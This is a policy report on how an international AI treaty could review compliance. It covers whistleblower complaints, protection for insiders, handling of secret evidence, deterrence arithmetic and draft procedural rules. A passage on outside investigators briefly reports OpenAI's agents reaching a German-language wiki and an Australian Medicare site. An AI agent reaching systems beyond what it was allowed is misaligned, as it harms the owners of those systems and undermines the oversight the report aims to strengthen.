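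The default in favour of findings is worth fighting harder for, because without it a large bloc can stop any conclusion it dislikes. Under the softer version, the finding that ministers did not consult the public would have stood, but the Parties would have voted on whether the convention required consultation. That would have answered part of Britain's complaint. Drafters could also phase the rule in over five years, much as the Aarhus Convention let new Parties delay public complaints.

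Fixed payments and independent members should lose less support because the payments are small, and a government that refused to accept independent members would probably not cooperate with them anyway.

Drafters must also decide where to put these rules. The Aarhus committee's procedure is in Decision I/7 of the Parties, which a later decision can change. In June 2026 the EU supported a British suggestion that the current review of the procedure could reopen Decision I/7, according to a statement published by the Council of the EU. An AI treaty could put the main protections in its own text. Governments would then need a formal amendment to weaken them, but they would also need one to correct a drafting mistake.

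## Adapt public complaints to AI companies and state secrets

People who live near a landfill can watch the lorries arrive, photograph the waste and ask the council for the site's permit. If the council refuses, they have most of what they need to complain to the Aarhus committee. Few people outside an AI developer can see a training run, and fewer still can tell whether the national regulator examined it properly. A treaty that let the public complain about weak oversight would therefore depend on a small number of well-placed people, many of whom could lose their jobs, or in some countries their freedom, for complaining.

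### Who would hold the evidence

Most of these people would probably be insiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists of notable cases. At least 27 had worked for the organisation they reported, and 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation. The sample includes only people who got attention, so it is a poor guide to those who stayed silent or were ignored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a large AI project tends to involve hundreds of employees, and notes that suppliers' staff could report undeclared data centres.

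Outsiders mostly see the effects of a failure. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) lists incidents in which OpenAI's agents reached a German-language wiki and an Australian Medicare site. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Such investigators can prove that something happened and when, but they rarely know what the company had told the regulator.

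The table suggests which groups should have standing, meaning the right to open a case and take part in it. Anyone else could still send the committee information.

| Group | What it could show | What it risks | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of developers and regulators | Skipped or backdated tests, unregistered training runs, incidents left out of reports | Dismissal, loss of shares, lawsuits; prosecution if the work is classified | Yes, with their names sealed |
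| Contractors | Results of tests they ran; equipment they installed in undeclared data centres | Loss of contracts, often without legal protection | Yes, with their names sealed |
| Independent evaluators | What the company let them examine; differences between their report and the regulator's account | Loss of access and future work | Yes, even if their contract forbids it |
| Journalists | Documents and testimony from several sources | Lawsuits, pressure to name sources | Yes, without naming sources |
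| Customers and victims | When an incident occurred and when the company told them | Usually little | Yes, for incidents that affected them |
| Rival firms | Unusual purchases of chips, implausible safety claims | Counter-complaints, exposure of their own secrets | No, information only |
| Foreign citizens | Any of the above, depending on their work; harm in their own country | Visa bans, danger to relatives | The same as nationals |

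Rivals can be valuable sources. Harry Markopolos, one of the few outsiders in Beri and Baker's sample, worked for an investment firm that competed with Bernard Madoff's, and he determined that Madoff's returns were impossible. He first warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000, eight years before the fraud collapsed. But a rival with full standing could use a case to delay the other company's product or read its defence. If the rival were only an informant, it could submit its evidence without seeing the other company's reply.

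### Legal protection at the end of 2026

The European Union protects the widest range of people. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act. According to Koivula and Koch, the directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, who can report inside the organisation, to the authorities or, in some situations, to the public.

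They can also write to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an online inbox that accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that advises insiders, says anyone who learned of a problem through work can use the inbox. However, an engineer in California who used it could probably not rely on the directive if her employer dismissed her.

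She would have to rely mainly on California's SB 53, which has two levels of protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the law, such as a missing incident report or a false statement about safety. Only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents may report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage.

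SB 53 protects neither contractors nor outside evaluators. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also weakened other safeguards. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company the Institute knew of that was large enough to be required to provide the anonymous internal channel.

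New York protects contractors too, and covers reports of serious public dangers that break no law. Britain's general employment law, which would cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the United States had no federal law for AI whistleblowers in August 2026. A Senate bill from May 2025 would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors.

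There is little evidence of how insiders use these laws, partly because the main ones are new. The EU inbox opened on 24 November 2025, according to the certification company AI CERTs. The directive did not cover reports about the AI Act until more than eight months later. In the best-known recent dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

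Whoever is right in this dispute, a treaty would have to close a gap in whistleblower protection. California protects reports to its Attorney General, federal authorities, other public bodies, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem. METR, a private organisation, fits none of these categories. A treaty committee probably wouldn't either, so an employer could lawfully fire someone for writing to it. The treaty should require each Party's national law to protect employees, contractors and evaluators who report to the committee, and to void any contract term that forbids such reports. The committee could check compliance on the first day by reading the statutes.

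### A deadline for national remedies

Governments will want complainants to try national remedies first, with good reason, because a regulator can demand documents that a committee cannot. But a court case can take years, during which a developer may replace the disputed model several times. Complainants also often have no suitable case to bring. For example, a dismissed engineer can sue her employer, but she may have no right to sue a regulator for failing to read a safety test.

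Most insiders try to solve the problem inside their organisation without being told to. About 75 per cent of the whistleblowers the SEC rewarded in its 2021 financial year had first raised their concerns internally, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI #16*. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported externally.

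A fixed deadline would suit AI better than the Aarhus rule, which leaves the committee to judge whether a national remedy was adequate. The complainant would first write to the regulator, and the committee could take the case if the regulator had not dealt with the complaint after three months, the AI Office's normal deadline for feedback. Complainants could skip this step if they accused the regulator itself, had no protected way to report, or described an immediate danger. The committee would leave compensation claims to national courts and examine only whether the Party's law had protected the employee.

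### Trade secrets and classified files

A complaint about a skipped safety test may contain details useful to competitors and foreign intelligence services. The committee usually doesn't need the most valuable details. To find out whether a regulator reviewed a test, it needs the date, the model version, the names of the people who signed and the regulator's reply, but not the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states agree in advance on what insiders may disclose. Insiders could describe a violation and explain how to investigate it, but could not hand over models, data or code.

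Trade secrets could go into a sealed file that members and a few named staff read on computers with no internet connection. The complainant and the public would receive a summary. SB 53 similarly exempts insiders' reports from California's public records law, according to a bill summary by Plural Policy.

Classified information is harder to handle because governments show it only to people they have vetted. A government that vetted the committee's members could exclude anyone it disliked, and the United States and China are unlikely to clear each other's experts. The Meeting of the Parties could instead approve a list of perhaps 20 experts, from which the Party under review would choose two. Those two would read the file in a secure room in that country, take no copies, and answer the committee's written questions, such as whether the regulator approved a training run before it began. *Verifying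 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a comparable compromise for searches of property and computers, in which an international judge appointed with the host country's consent would approve the warrants.

Relying on evidence that complainants have not seen would be less fair to them, because they could not challenge it. British courts have dealt with the same problem since the late 1990s by using special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read the secret material and argue for the excluded person. They are usually not allowed to discuss the material with that person, so they can miss mistakes that the person would notice. Complainants would still be better off with a special advocate than with nobody to challenge the secret evidence for them.

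Governments may also offer the committee intelligence about each other. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, partly because of American satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, would set up a special division to receive such material and keep it confidential. An AI committee should use intelligence to decide what to ask, but should base a finding on it only if the accused government has seen at least a summary. Otherwise a rival government could choose which facts the committee saw.

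### Anonymous sources

The Aarhus committee rejects anonymous complaints, although it can keep a complainant's name confidential. An AI committee should accept anonymous complaints as leads, because many insiders will not trust an unfamiliar international body with their names. But it should not find a Party in breach based on an anonymous statement unless a document or an independent second source supports it.

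Hiding a source's name does not protect them if other details identify them. Suppose four people saw a bad test result and one of them told the committee. If the committee sent a letter asking about that result, the company would know to question those four. The committee could instead ask the regulator for every test file from the same three months. The regulator would have more work, but it could not easily tell which file had prompted the request.

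Online inboxes also offer less protection against a government than against an employer. A state could film employees at their desks or tamper with their computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that relevant employees regularly visit a building that the other side has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. The state would have to consent to these visits, however, and might leave anyone who knew about a secret project off the list of visitors. Scher and Thiergart believe states could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews in less than a year.

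### Competitors and machine-written complaints

Open channels attract many complaints that produce no result. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips, though awards often relate to tips from earlier years. The office that sorts the tips has 30 to 50 employees, and critics consider it badly understaffed.

AI can increase the number of complaints a committee has to handle. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. The office believes part of the rise came from AI tools recommending it to people looking for help. Inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492, so a larger share of the complaints probably fell outside its mandate or lacked substance. Most of these complaints came from real people with real grievances, but a company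 or government that wanted to paralyse a committee could use AI to generate thousands of plausible complaints in an afternoon.

The committee should not reject a complaint because AI wrote it, since an engineer with poor English may have good reason to use AI. It could ask every complainant which duty the Party breached, when the breach happened, which record would prove it, and how the complainant knows. Staff would combine complaints about the same event, so that 4,000 copies would count as one, and would first read complaints backed by documents or direct knowledge.

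Suppose 5,000 complaints arrive in a year. At 20 minutes each, a first reading takes about 1,670 hours. If 2 per cent each need a further 40 hours of work, that adds 4,000 hours. At 1,600 working hours per person per year, the committee would need between three and four people just for this, more than half of a six-person secretariat. AI could help sort complaints, but not through a service run by a company that might be the subject of them. The secretariat would need a model it could run on its own computers, and people to check the complaints the model rejected.

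Some complaints may come from competitors, so informants should also declare any commercial interest, including payments from a rival, and the committee should check their documents against records they did not supply. If the committee finds that a company knowingly sent false evidence, it could name the company publicly.

### Open states and closed ones

A public trigger works best where people can speak freely, so it could expose more violations in open states than in closed ones. The Aarhus casebook already has far more cases about Britain than about Turkmenistan. Under an AI treaty, American employees and journalists would regularly send complaints to the committee, while a Chinese engineer who told a foreign body about a secret project could go to prison. After five years, the United States might have 20 findings against it and China none, even if China had supervised its developers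 less strictly. American senators would then have a good reason to oppose the treaty.

How safely people can complain depends on the project as well as the country. Even in the United States, someone who revealed a classified programme could go to prison. Private employers can silence people too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In China, the central government sometimes wants to hear about local failures. Local governments under-reported pollution during a clean-air campaign in the 2010s, and Beijing sent its own inspectors. Beijing might tolerate a complaint about provincial officials who shielded a local AI company, but it would probably not tolerate one about a project it had ordered itself.

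Letting foreigners and exiles file complaints would bring in some evidence from closed states. Foreign suppliers know what they delivered, and former employees know how a laboratory worked when they left. Both *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and the draft treaty on superintelligence would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Precedents include a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

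But exiles' knowledge goes out of date quickly, and many have relatives who cannot leave. They may also have reasons to exaggerate. An Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 described mobile weapons laboratories, and the United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq. He later admitted he had made it up.

If the secretariat could refer cases itself, individuals would not have to risk accusing a government. The Aarhus secretariat has this power but has hardly used it, so an AI treaty should make referral compulsory when published evidence contradicts a Party's report. For example, if satellite images showed a large data centre that was missing from the register, the secretariat would have to write to the government within 30 days. This rule would still favour closed states, because they publish less that could contradict their reports.

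The committee could also draw conclusions from a government's silence. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights presumes that a complaint is true if the government does not answer it and no other evidence contradicts it. International judges have been more cautious about military secrets. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania alone controlled the area. But when Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

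For AI, a Party's silence can justify only a narrow finding. If a Party does not produce its approval for a known training run, the committee can find that the Party failed to supply a required record, but not that it is hiding a second run. The presumption would not apply to a Party that promptly sends false documents.

### Automatic triggers

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University propose inspections that can begin without an accusation. They argue that states seldom demand an inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. A new AI organisation would therefore monitor power grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data volunteered by operators. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically allow the organisation to inspect.

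The proposal came out of a two-day research event that used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. The event also included an analysis of the record of challenge inspections, which one state demands of another, but the proposal was presented without those results, so its explanation for the lack of accusations is hard to check. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention used its right to demand such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, although several accused others of violations. They may have feared a powerful ally, wanted to protect their intelligence sources, or wanted to avoid an inspection in return.

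| | Automatic trigger | Public trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What opens a case | A missing report or an unusual figure | A complaint from someone with evidence |
| What it finds best | Undeclared data centres, gaps in records | Sham tests, hidden incidents, pressure on a regulator |
| Who takes a risk | No individual | The complainant and possibly relatives |
| Weakness in closed states | The government may withhold or falsify the data | People are afraid to speak |
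| How others could abuse it | Keeping activity just below the threshold | False or mass complaints |

An automatic trigger formally treats all Parties alike, which would answer part of the American objection, but much of the data would still come from the governments under review. High power use also doesn't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers, so specialists would have to interpret each alarm. According to the Uppsala paper, inspectors at existing organisations earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. By the paper's estimate, AI capabilities will change every six to 24 months, so the thresholds would also need frequent revision.

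Without new monitoring equipment, a treaty could start by opening cases based on paperwork. A missed deadline would open a case, as under the Paris Agreement. A case would also open if the number of chips that exporters reported sending to a country differed greatly from the number in its register of data centres. That comparison would miss chips that a country made for itself, which is a serious weakness in China's case.

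Drafters could also require the committee to interview staff at a Party's regulator and frontier developers if the Party reported no incidents, penalties or whistleblower cases for a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. The committee should choose interviewees from a full staff list and speak to them in private. If a government refused the interviews or insisted on sitting in, the committee could record publicly that it had been unable to check the Party's report, so that readers would not mistake a lack of complaints for good supervision.

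## Estimate what the review can detect and deter

A committee may find nothing wrong with a Party because the regulator is doing its job or because the committee missed a breach. Two calculations show how much a clean result should reassure the other Parties, and when the risk of discovery would deter a government from cheating. All the numbers are illustrative, since no AI treaty has a record to estimate real ones from.

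### What a clean file proves

Suppose 100 states join the treaty and 20 of them tolerate breaches, for instance by letting a favoured company skip safety tests. The committee examines each state's documents and either flags a problem or gives the state a clean file. It gives a clean file to 90 per cent of compliant states and flags the rest because they have lost a document or made a clerical mistake. It also gives one to 70 per cent of the states that tolerate breaches, because their ministries can usually still produce the paperwork.

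On these assumptions, 72 of the 80 compliant states and 14 of the 20 breaching states get clean files. Of the 86 clean files, 14, or about 16 per cent, belong to states in breach. A clean file therefore lowers the chance that a state is in breach by only about four percentage points, from 20 per cent before the review.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence. The rule divides the share of states that are in breach and have a clean file by the share of all states that have a clean file:

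P(breach given a clean file) = (0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.14 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.16.

Now suppose employees and other members of the public can complain. Breaching states then get clean files only 35 per cent of the time. The rate for compliant states also drops, to 85 per cent, because some complaints are mistaken. There are now 68 clean files from compliant states and 7 from breaching ones, so the chance that a state with a clean file is in breach is 7 ÷ 75, or about 9 per cent.

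A flag does not prove that a state is in breach. From documents alone, the committee flags 14 states, of which 6 (about 43 per cent) are in breach. With complaints as well, it flags 25, of which 13 (52 per cent) are in breach. Adding complaints more than doubles the number of breaching states caught, but almost half of the flagged states are still not in breach. A flag should therefore open an inquiry, in which the committee requests more files and hears the government, and should not by itself lead to a penalty.

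The results depend heavily on how many states are in breach to begin with, which nobody would know. The table repeats the illustrative calculation for three assumed starting numbers.

| States in breach | Chance of breach after a clean file: documents only | Clean file: with complaints | Chance of breach after a flag: documents only | Flag: with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 14% | 19% |
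| 20% | 16% | 9% | 43% | 52% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 75% | 81% |

The chance of a breach before any review will differ between duties. Few governments would fail to name a regulator, but many might be lenient with a national company in a close race, so a clean file on the first duty deserves more trust than one on the second. A clean file also means less when it comes from a country where people are afraid to complain. The committee then has only documents to rely on, and a clean file leaves a 16 per cent chance of a breach instead of 9 per cent.

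A long run of clean files is weaker evidence of compliance than the same number of independent tests would be, because a project hidden well enough to escape the first document review will probably escape later ones too. If each year's review were independent, five clean files in a row would reduce the estimated chance of a breach from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent, but the actual reduction is probably smaller.

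The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, shows how long a treaty violation can stay hidden. The country had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on states' own reports and has no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. Its scale became clear to Western governments only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and another, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992.

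### What the risk of discovery deters

A government that is considering a breach can compare what it would gain with what it might lose. Call the gain g, the probability that the committee detects and proves the breach p, and the resulting loss L. The threat deters the breach if

p × L > g.

This resembles the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, with the chance of discovery added. But a state that can leave the treaty will do so if the penalty costs more than leaving. It therefore never loses more than its membership is worth, V, and the condition becomes

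p × V > g.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a breach is worth 10 to a state and membership is worth 20. The expected loss is 6 if p is 0.30 and 13 if p is 0.65, so the state comes out ahead by breaching only in the first case. The expected loss equals the gain when p is 0.50.

These two values of p are the rates at which the two reviews flagged breaching states. They are optimistic, because the committee still has to prove the breach and the Parties have to act on its findings. If the inquiry confirmed only two thirds of the flagged breaches, p would fall from 0.65 to 0.43 and breaching would again be worthwhile for the state. Deterrence would weaken in the same way if the Meeting of the Parties often postponed its decisions.

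Penalising every flagged state would not solve this problem. Breaching states would expect to lose 13, but compliant states would also expect to lose 3, because the committee flags 15 per cent of them. Complying would therefore reduce a state's expected loss by only 10, the same amount it could gain from the breach.

Acting sooner would help more. The condition assumes that the state keeps its gain even if the committee catches the violation. If the other Parties respond early enough to cancel the gain as well, the state loses V + g when caught, and the required probability falls from one half to one third. Getting the same reduction from a harsher penalty would require raising the value of membership from 20 to 30.

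Even slow and imperfect review could be enough to deter breaches of many duties. If hiding a minor incident is worth 1 to a government, a detection probability just above 5 per cent deters it from doing so. The few breaches that could be worth as much as membership are harder to deter.

### A model of a secret advance during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses one of these difficult cases, in which two rival countries agree to pause development of more capable AI. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time. If the rival does, both countries go back to racing.

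Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7, and a timely response reduces its payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. A detection probability of 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent, is enough to deter it. These payoffs are also illustrative, as Gan makes clear, but they show that deterrence does not require near-certain detection.

However, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That may be unacceptable if one success could be disastrous. Reducing the success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, but the countries in the example are willing to pay for less than twice as much.

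The rival also has little time to respond. Gan assumes that the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so this catch-up time falls to 5.7 months after two years. As it shrinks, the monitoring needed for deterrence becomes more expensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader, the catch-up time would be only 4.4 months from the start.

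A compliance committee would struggle to work this fast. The Aarhus committee gives a government five months just to answer a complaint, and after two years that is most of the time available. A committee could still find that a government had cheated, but the rival would learn of it too late to prevent the advance.

### What membership could be worth

The value of membership is how much better off a state is inside the treaty than outside it. Drafters can raise this value by offering members benefits that can later be suspended, as the Kyoto Protocol did with access to its carbon markets. The table compares five possibilities.

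| Benefit | Who would miss it most | Problem with suspending it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced chips | Countries that import them | Chips already delivered keep working; countries that make their own lose little |
| Access to markets | Developers that sell AI services abroad | Foreign customers may depend on those services |
| Shared safety research | Countries with few researchers | Members cannot take back what they have shared, and accidents become more likely |
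| Incident alerts | Small regulators | The regulator becomes even less able to prevent accidents |
| Mutual recognition of safety approvals | Developers that operate in many countries | A large home market softens the loss |

Chips are probably the most valuable of these to most governments. The United States has already tried to trade them for commitments. Under its AI diffusion rule, other governments could obtain American chips if they adopted American technology standards and protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 and made separate deals instead. Just Security cites media reports that the United Arab Emirates may buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year. At the 2025 price of an Nvidia H100, about $31,000, these would cost more than $15 billion a year. A country with plans on this scale would have a strong reason to keep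 its regulator in good standing.

The same threat would not work on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips. It might work on China, which is still trying to build its own supply chain, but only if Washington were willing to bargain over its export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises keeping both export controls and access to American models out of the talks. That might make the talks easier, but it would remove the benefits China would most want from a treaty.

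Safety research is more useful as an incentive to stay in the agreement than as a benefit that can be withdrawn. In Gan's example, if both countries commit to the same level of safety research, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. This lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence from about 32 to 27 per cent and keeps the agreement worthwhile for about 25 months instead of 19.

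Countries that are behind in AI may also doubt that they will receive what the leaders promise. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that a leading state could break a promise to share the benefits of AI once it was too far ahead for anyone to hold it to that promise. Members could reduce this risk by delivering the benefits in regular instalments from the start, much as donors to the ozone treaty paid for Russia's phase-out in stages.

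### What treaty proposals offer and threaten

Published proposals range from treaties with almost no penalties to one that permits military attacks. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional AI safety treaty is near the mild end. It leaves enforcement to the states themselves and sets no penalty for a government that lets a developer continue after the safety institutes order a pause.

The paper discusses what might persuade states to join, including joint research, a share of AI's benefits, and trade. It presents the last two as the most promising, and cites research showing that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But the proposed treaty promises neither a share of AI's benefits nor trade, so its members would have little to lose by breaking it.

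The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a much harsher treaty, which would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out a version of it in detail. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to non-members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters, helping poorer countries with the costs, and banning imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty.

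A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's executive council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the state give up AI hardware. As a last resort, it could recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

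Leaving would not remove these threats. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Other states could still attack its AI facilities afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The draft thus makes V much larger by making it dangerous to be outside the treaty.

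Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends requiring only four months' notice to leave a treaty, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members could then respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. He also argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that gives them no acceptable way to leave.

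MIRI's penalties depend on its inspections. Its treaty would put inspectors and cameras in data centres and allow short-notice visits to suspected sites, which would produce much better evidence than a committee that reads documents and complaints. In the illustrative calculation, 12 of the 25 flagged states were compliant, so a treaty that copied the Protective Actions without the inspections might lead to attacks on countries that had done nothing wrong. The draft would make this more likely because it lets a state act on its own judgement of the evidence before the council reviews the action.

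Harsh treatment also does not always stop a determined government. The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond to a dangerous programme. North Korea suffered severe sanctions after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but built nuclear weapons anyway. Repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear facilities risked war, and the risk would be far greater if the target were a data centre in the United States or China.

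### Why a leading state might still cheat

Suppose the leaders of a powerful country believe that a secret training run would give it a lasting military and economic advantage. On the same illustrative scale, they value that advantage at 40 and membership at 20. Even if detection were certain, the country would lose a membership worth only half of what it gained. Better reviewers and more complaints can raise p to 1 at most, so they cannot deter this breach.

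Membership may be worth little to such a country anyway. Finke concludes that if treaty members cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure, the great powers would have few material reasons to comply and would mainly be concerned about their reputation. He adds that a good reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trade with the rest of the world, which is uncertain.

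Great powers can also block penalties. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, but Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes there. In principle, MIRI's annotated draft avoids this problem because its 15-member council would decide on violations by majority vote. But the version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with only the United States and China on the council, and neither would be likely to vote for sanctions against itself.

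National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a similar argument about China. It says China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop other countries from enforcing China's obligations. The institute also expects AI rules to disadvantage the United States. American commitments are not always dependable either. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still confirming that Iran was complying.

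Distrust can defeat a treaty even if neither side wants to cheat. On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. In Gan's model, a race between the two countries remains a stable outcome even when they have enough monitoring to support cooperation, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

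### Whether fear of accidents lowers the gain

Supporters of a treaty reply that these calculations exaggerate the gain from cheating, because an accident would also harm the country that caused it. Suppose the secret training run is still worth 40 if it goes well, but adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 300 for the country. The expected loss of 30 reduces the gain to 10, and a detection probability of 0.65 is then enough again.

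Fear can also make membership more valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more security a country gives up by abandoning it. There is some historical support for this. Finke notes that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept international inspections they might otherwise have considered an intrusion on their sovereignty.

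This reply depends on what leaders believe about the danger. If they put the added chance of disaster at 5 per cent instead of 10, the expected loss falls to 15 and the gain from cheating rises to 25. That is more than membership is worth, so even certain detection would not deter them. Two governments could read the same safety research and disagree by this much. The less worried government would have more reason to cheat, and its rival could not be sure how worried it was.

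Fear may also affect the treaty's terms more than the temptation to break them. Two frightened governments would probably agree on a lower limit for AI development, but each could still gain by going slightly over it, because that government would keep the whole advantage while sharing the added danger with everyone else. Fear therefore deters a reckless dash for superintelligence better than it deters small, repeated violations.

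Too much fear could even weaken deterrence. When Gan assumes that a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart its own programme. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to fear a response. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by then the agreement is worth its cost for only about four more months. If a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately at the same monitoring cost.

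A committee can give governments better evidence about the dangers of AI, though it cannot control how much they fear it. Scholefield and colleagues expect that the public and politicians may support strong measures only after they have seen harm, and recommend incident reporting partly for this reason. If the committee confirmed and published the facts of serious incidents, governments that had underestimated the danger might see less to gain from a secret project. The same reports could also reassure governments if serious incidents turned out to be rare.

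## Test a draft procedure on three cases

Writing out the rules of a compliance procedure and applying them to particular cases can reveal its weak points. The twelve illustrative rules below combine features of existing treaties with changes for AI. They assume that the Parties recognise each other's safety approvals and that a Party can lose this recognition.

### Twelve draft rules

1. Nine members serve a single term of eight years. Anyone who has taken instructions from a government, a regulator or a frontier developer in the past two years is ineligible. The number of members comes from the Aarhus Convention, which allows a second term and has no written ban on officials. If a member resigns, the governments that run the treaty between meetings choose a replacement, but the committee must approve the choice. This safeguard appears in UNECE's *Draft Decision on Review of Compliance*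 (2007), written for Aarhus's protocol on pollution registers.

2. The committee reviews only duties that leave a dated record. Each Party must maintain a regulator, register large training runs, issue a written decision on every safety test, protect whistleblowers and penalise breaches. The regulator must pass serious incident reports to the secretariat within two weeks, and the Party must report on all these duties every 26 weeks. The fixed filing dates come from the Paris Agreement, and the duty to have a working regulator is based on Kyoto's national systems. This committee may check whether a report is complete and consistent without the Party's consent, which the Paris committee needs before it can take up serious inconsistencies.

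3. The day after each deadline, the secretariat publishes a table of what every Party has filed. It opens a case if a document is still missing two weeks later, or if a document's own dates show that it was late. This is stricter than the Paris trigger. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), the committee opened no cases against six Parties whose climate plans arrived late but before its April meeting ended.

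4. Anyone in any country may complain, as under Aarhus, but new Parties cannot opt out. Complainants must first give the national regulator 13 weeks to respond, unless they accuse the regulator itself, have no protected way to report, or describe an immediate danger. Parties may report themselves or each other. The secretariat must open a case within four weeks if published evidence contradicts a Party's report, whereas the Aarhus secretariat can choose whether to ask questions.

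5. Staff have four weeks to screen a complaint and may reject it if it is abusive, trivial or plainly unfounded. UNECE's *Draft Decision I/[..] Review of Compliance* (2006) traces the last two grounds to the treaties on hazardous waste and on genetically modified organisms. Aarhus rejects anonymous complaints. This committee accepts them as leads, but needs a document or a second independent source before it relies on them.

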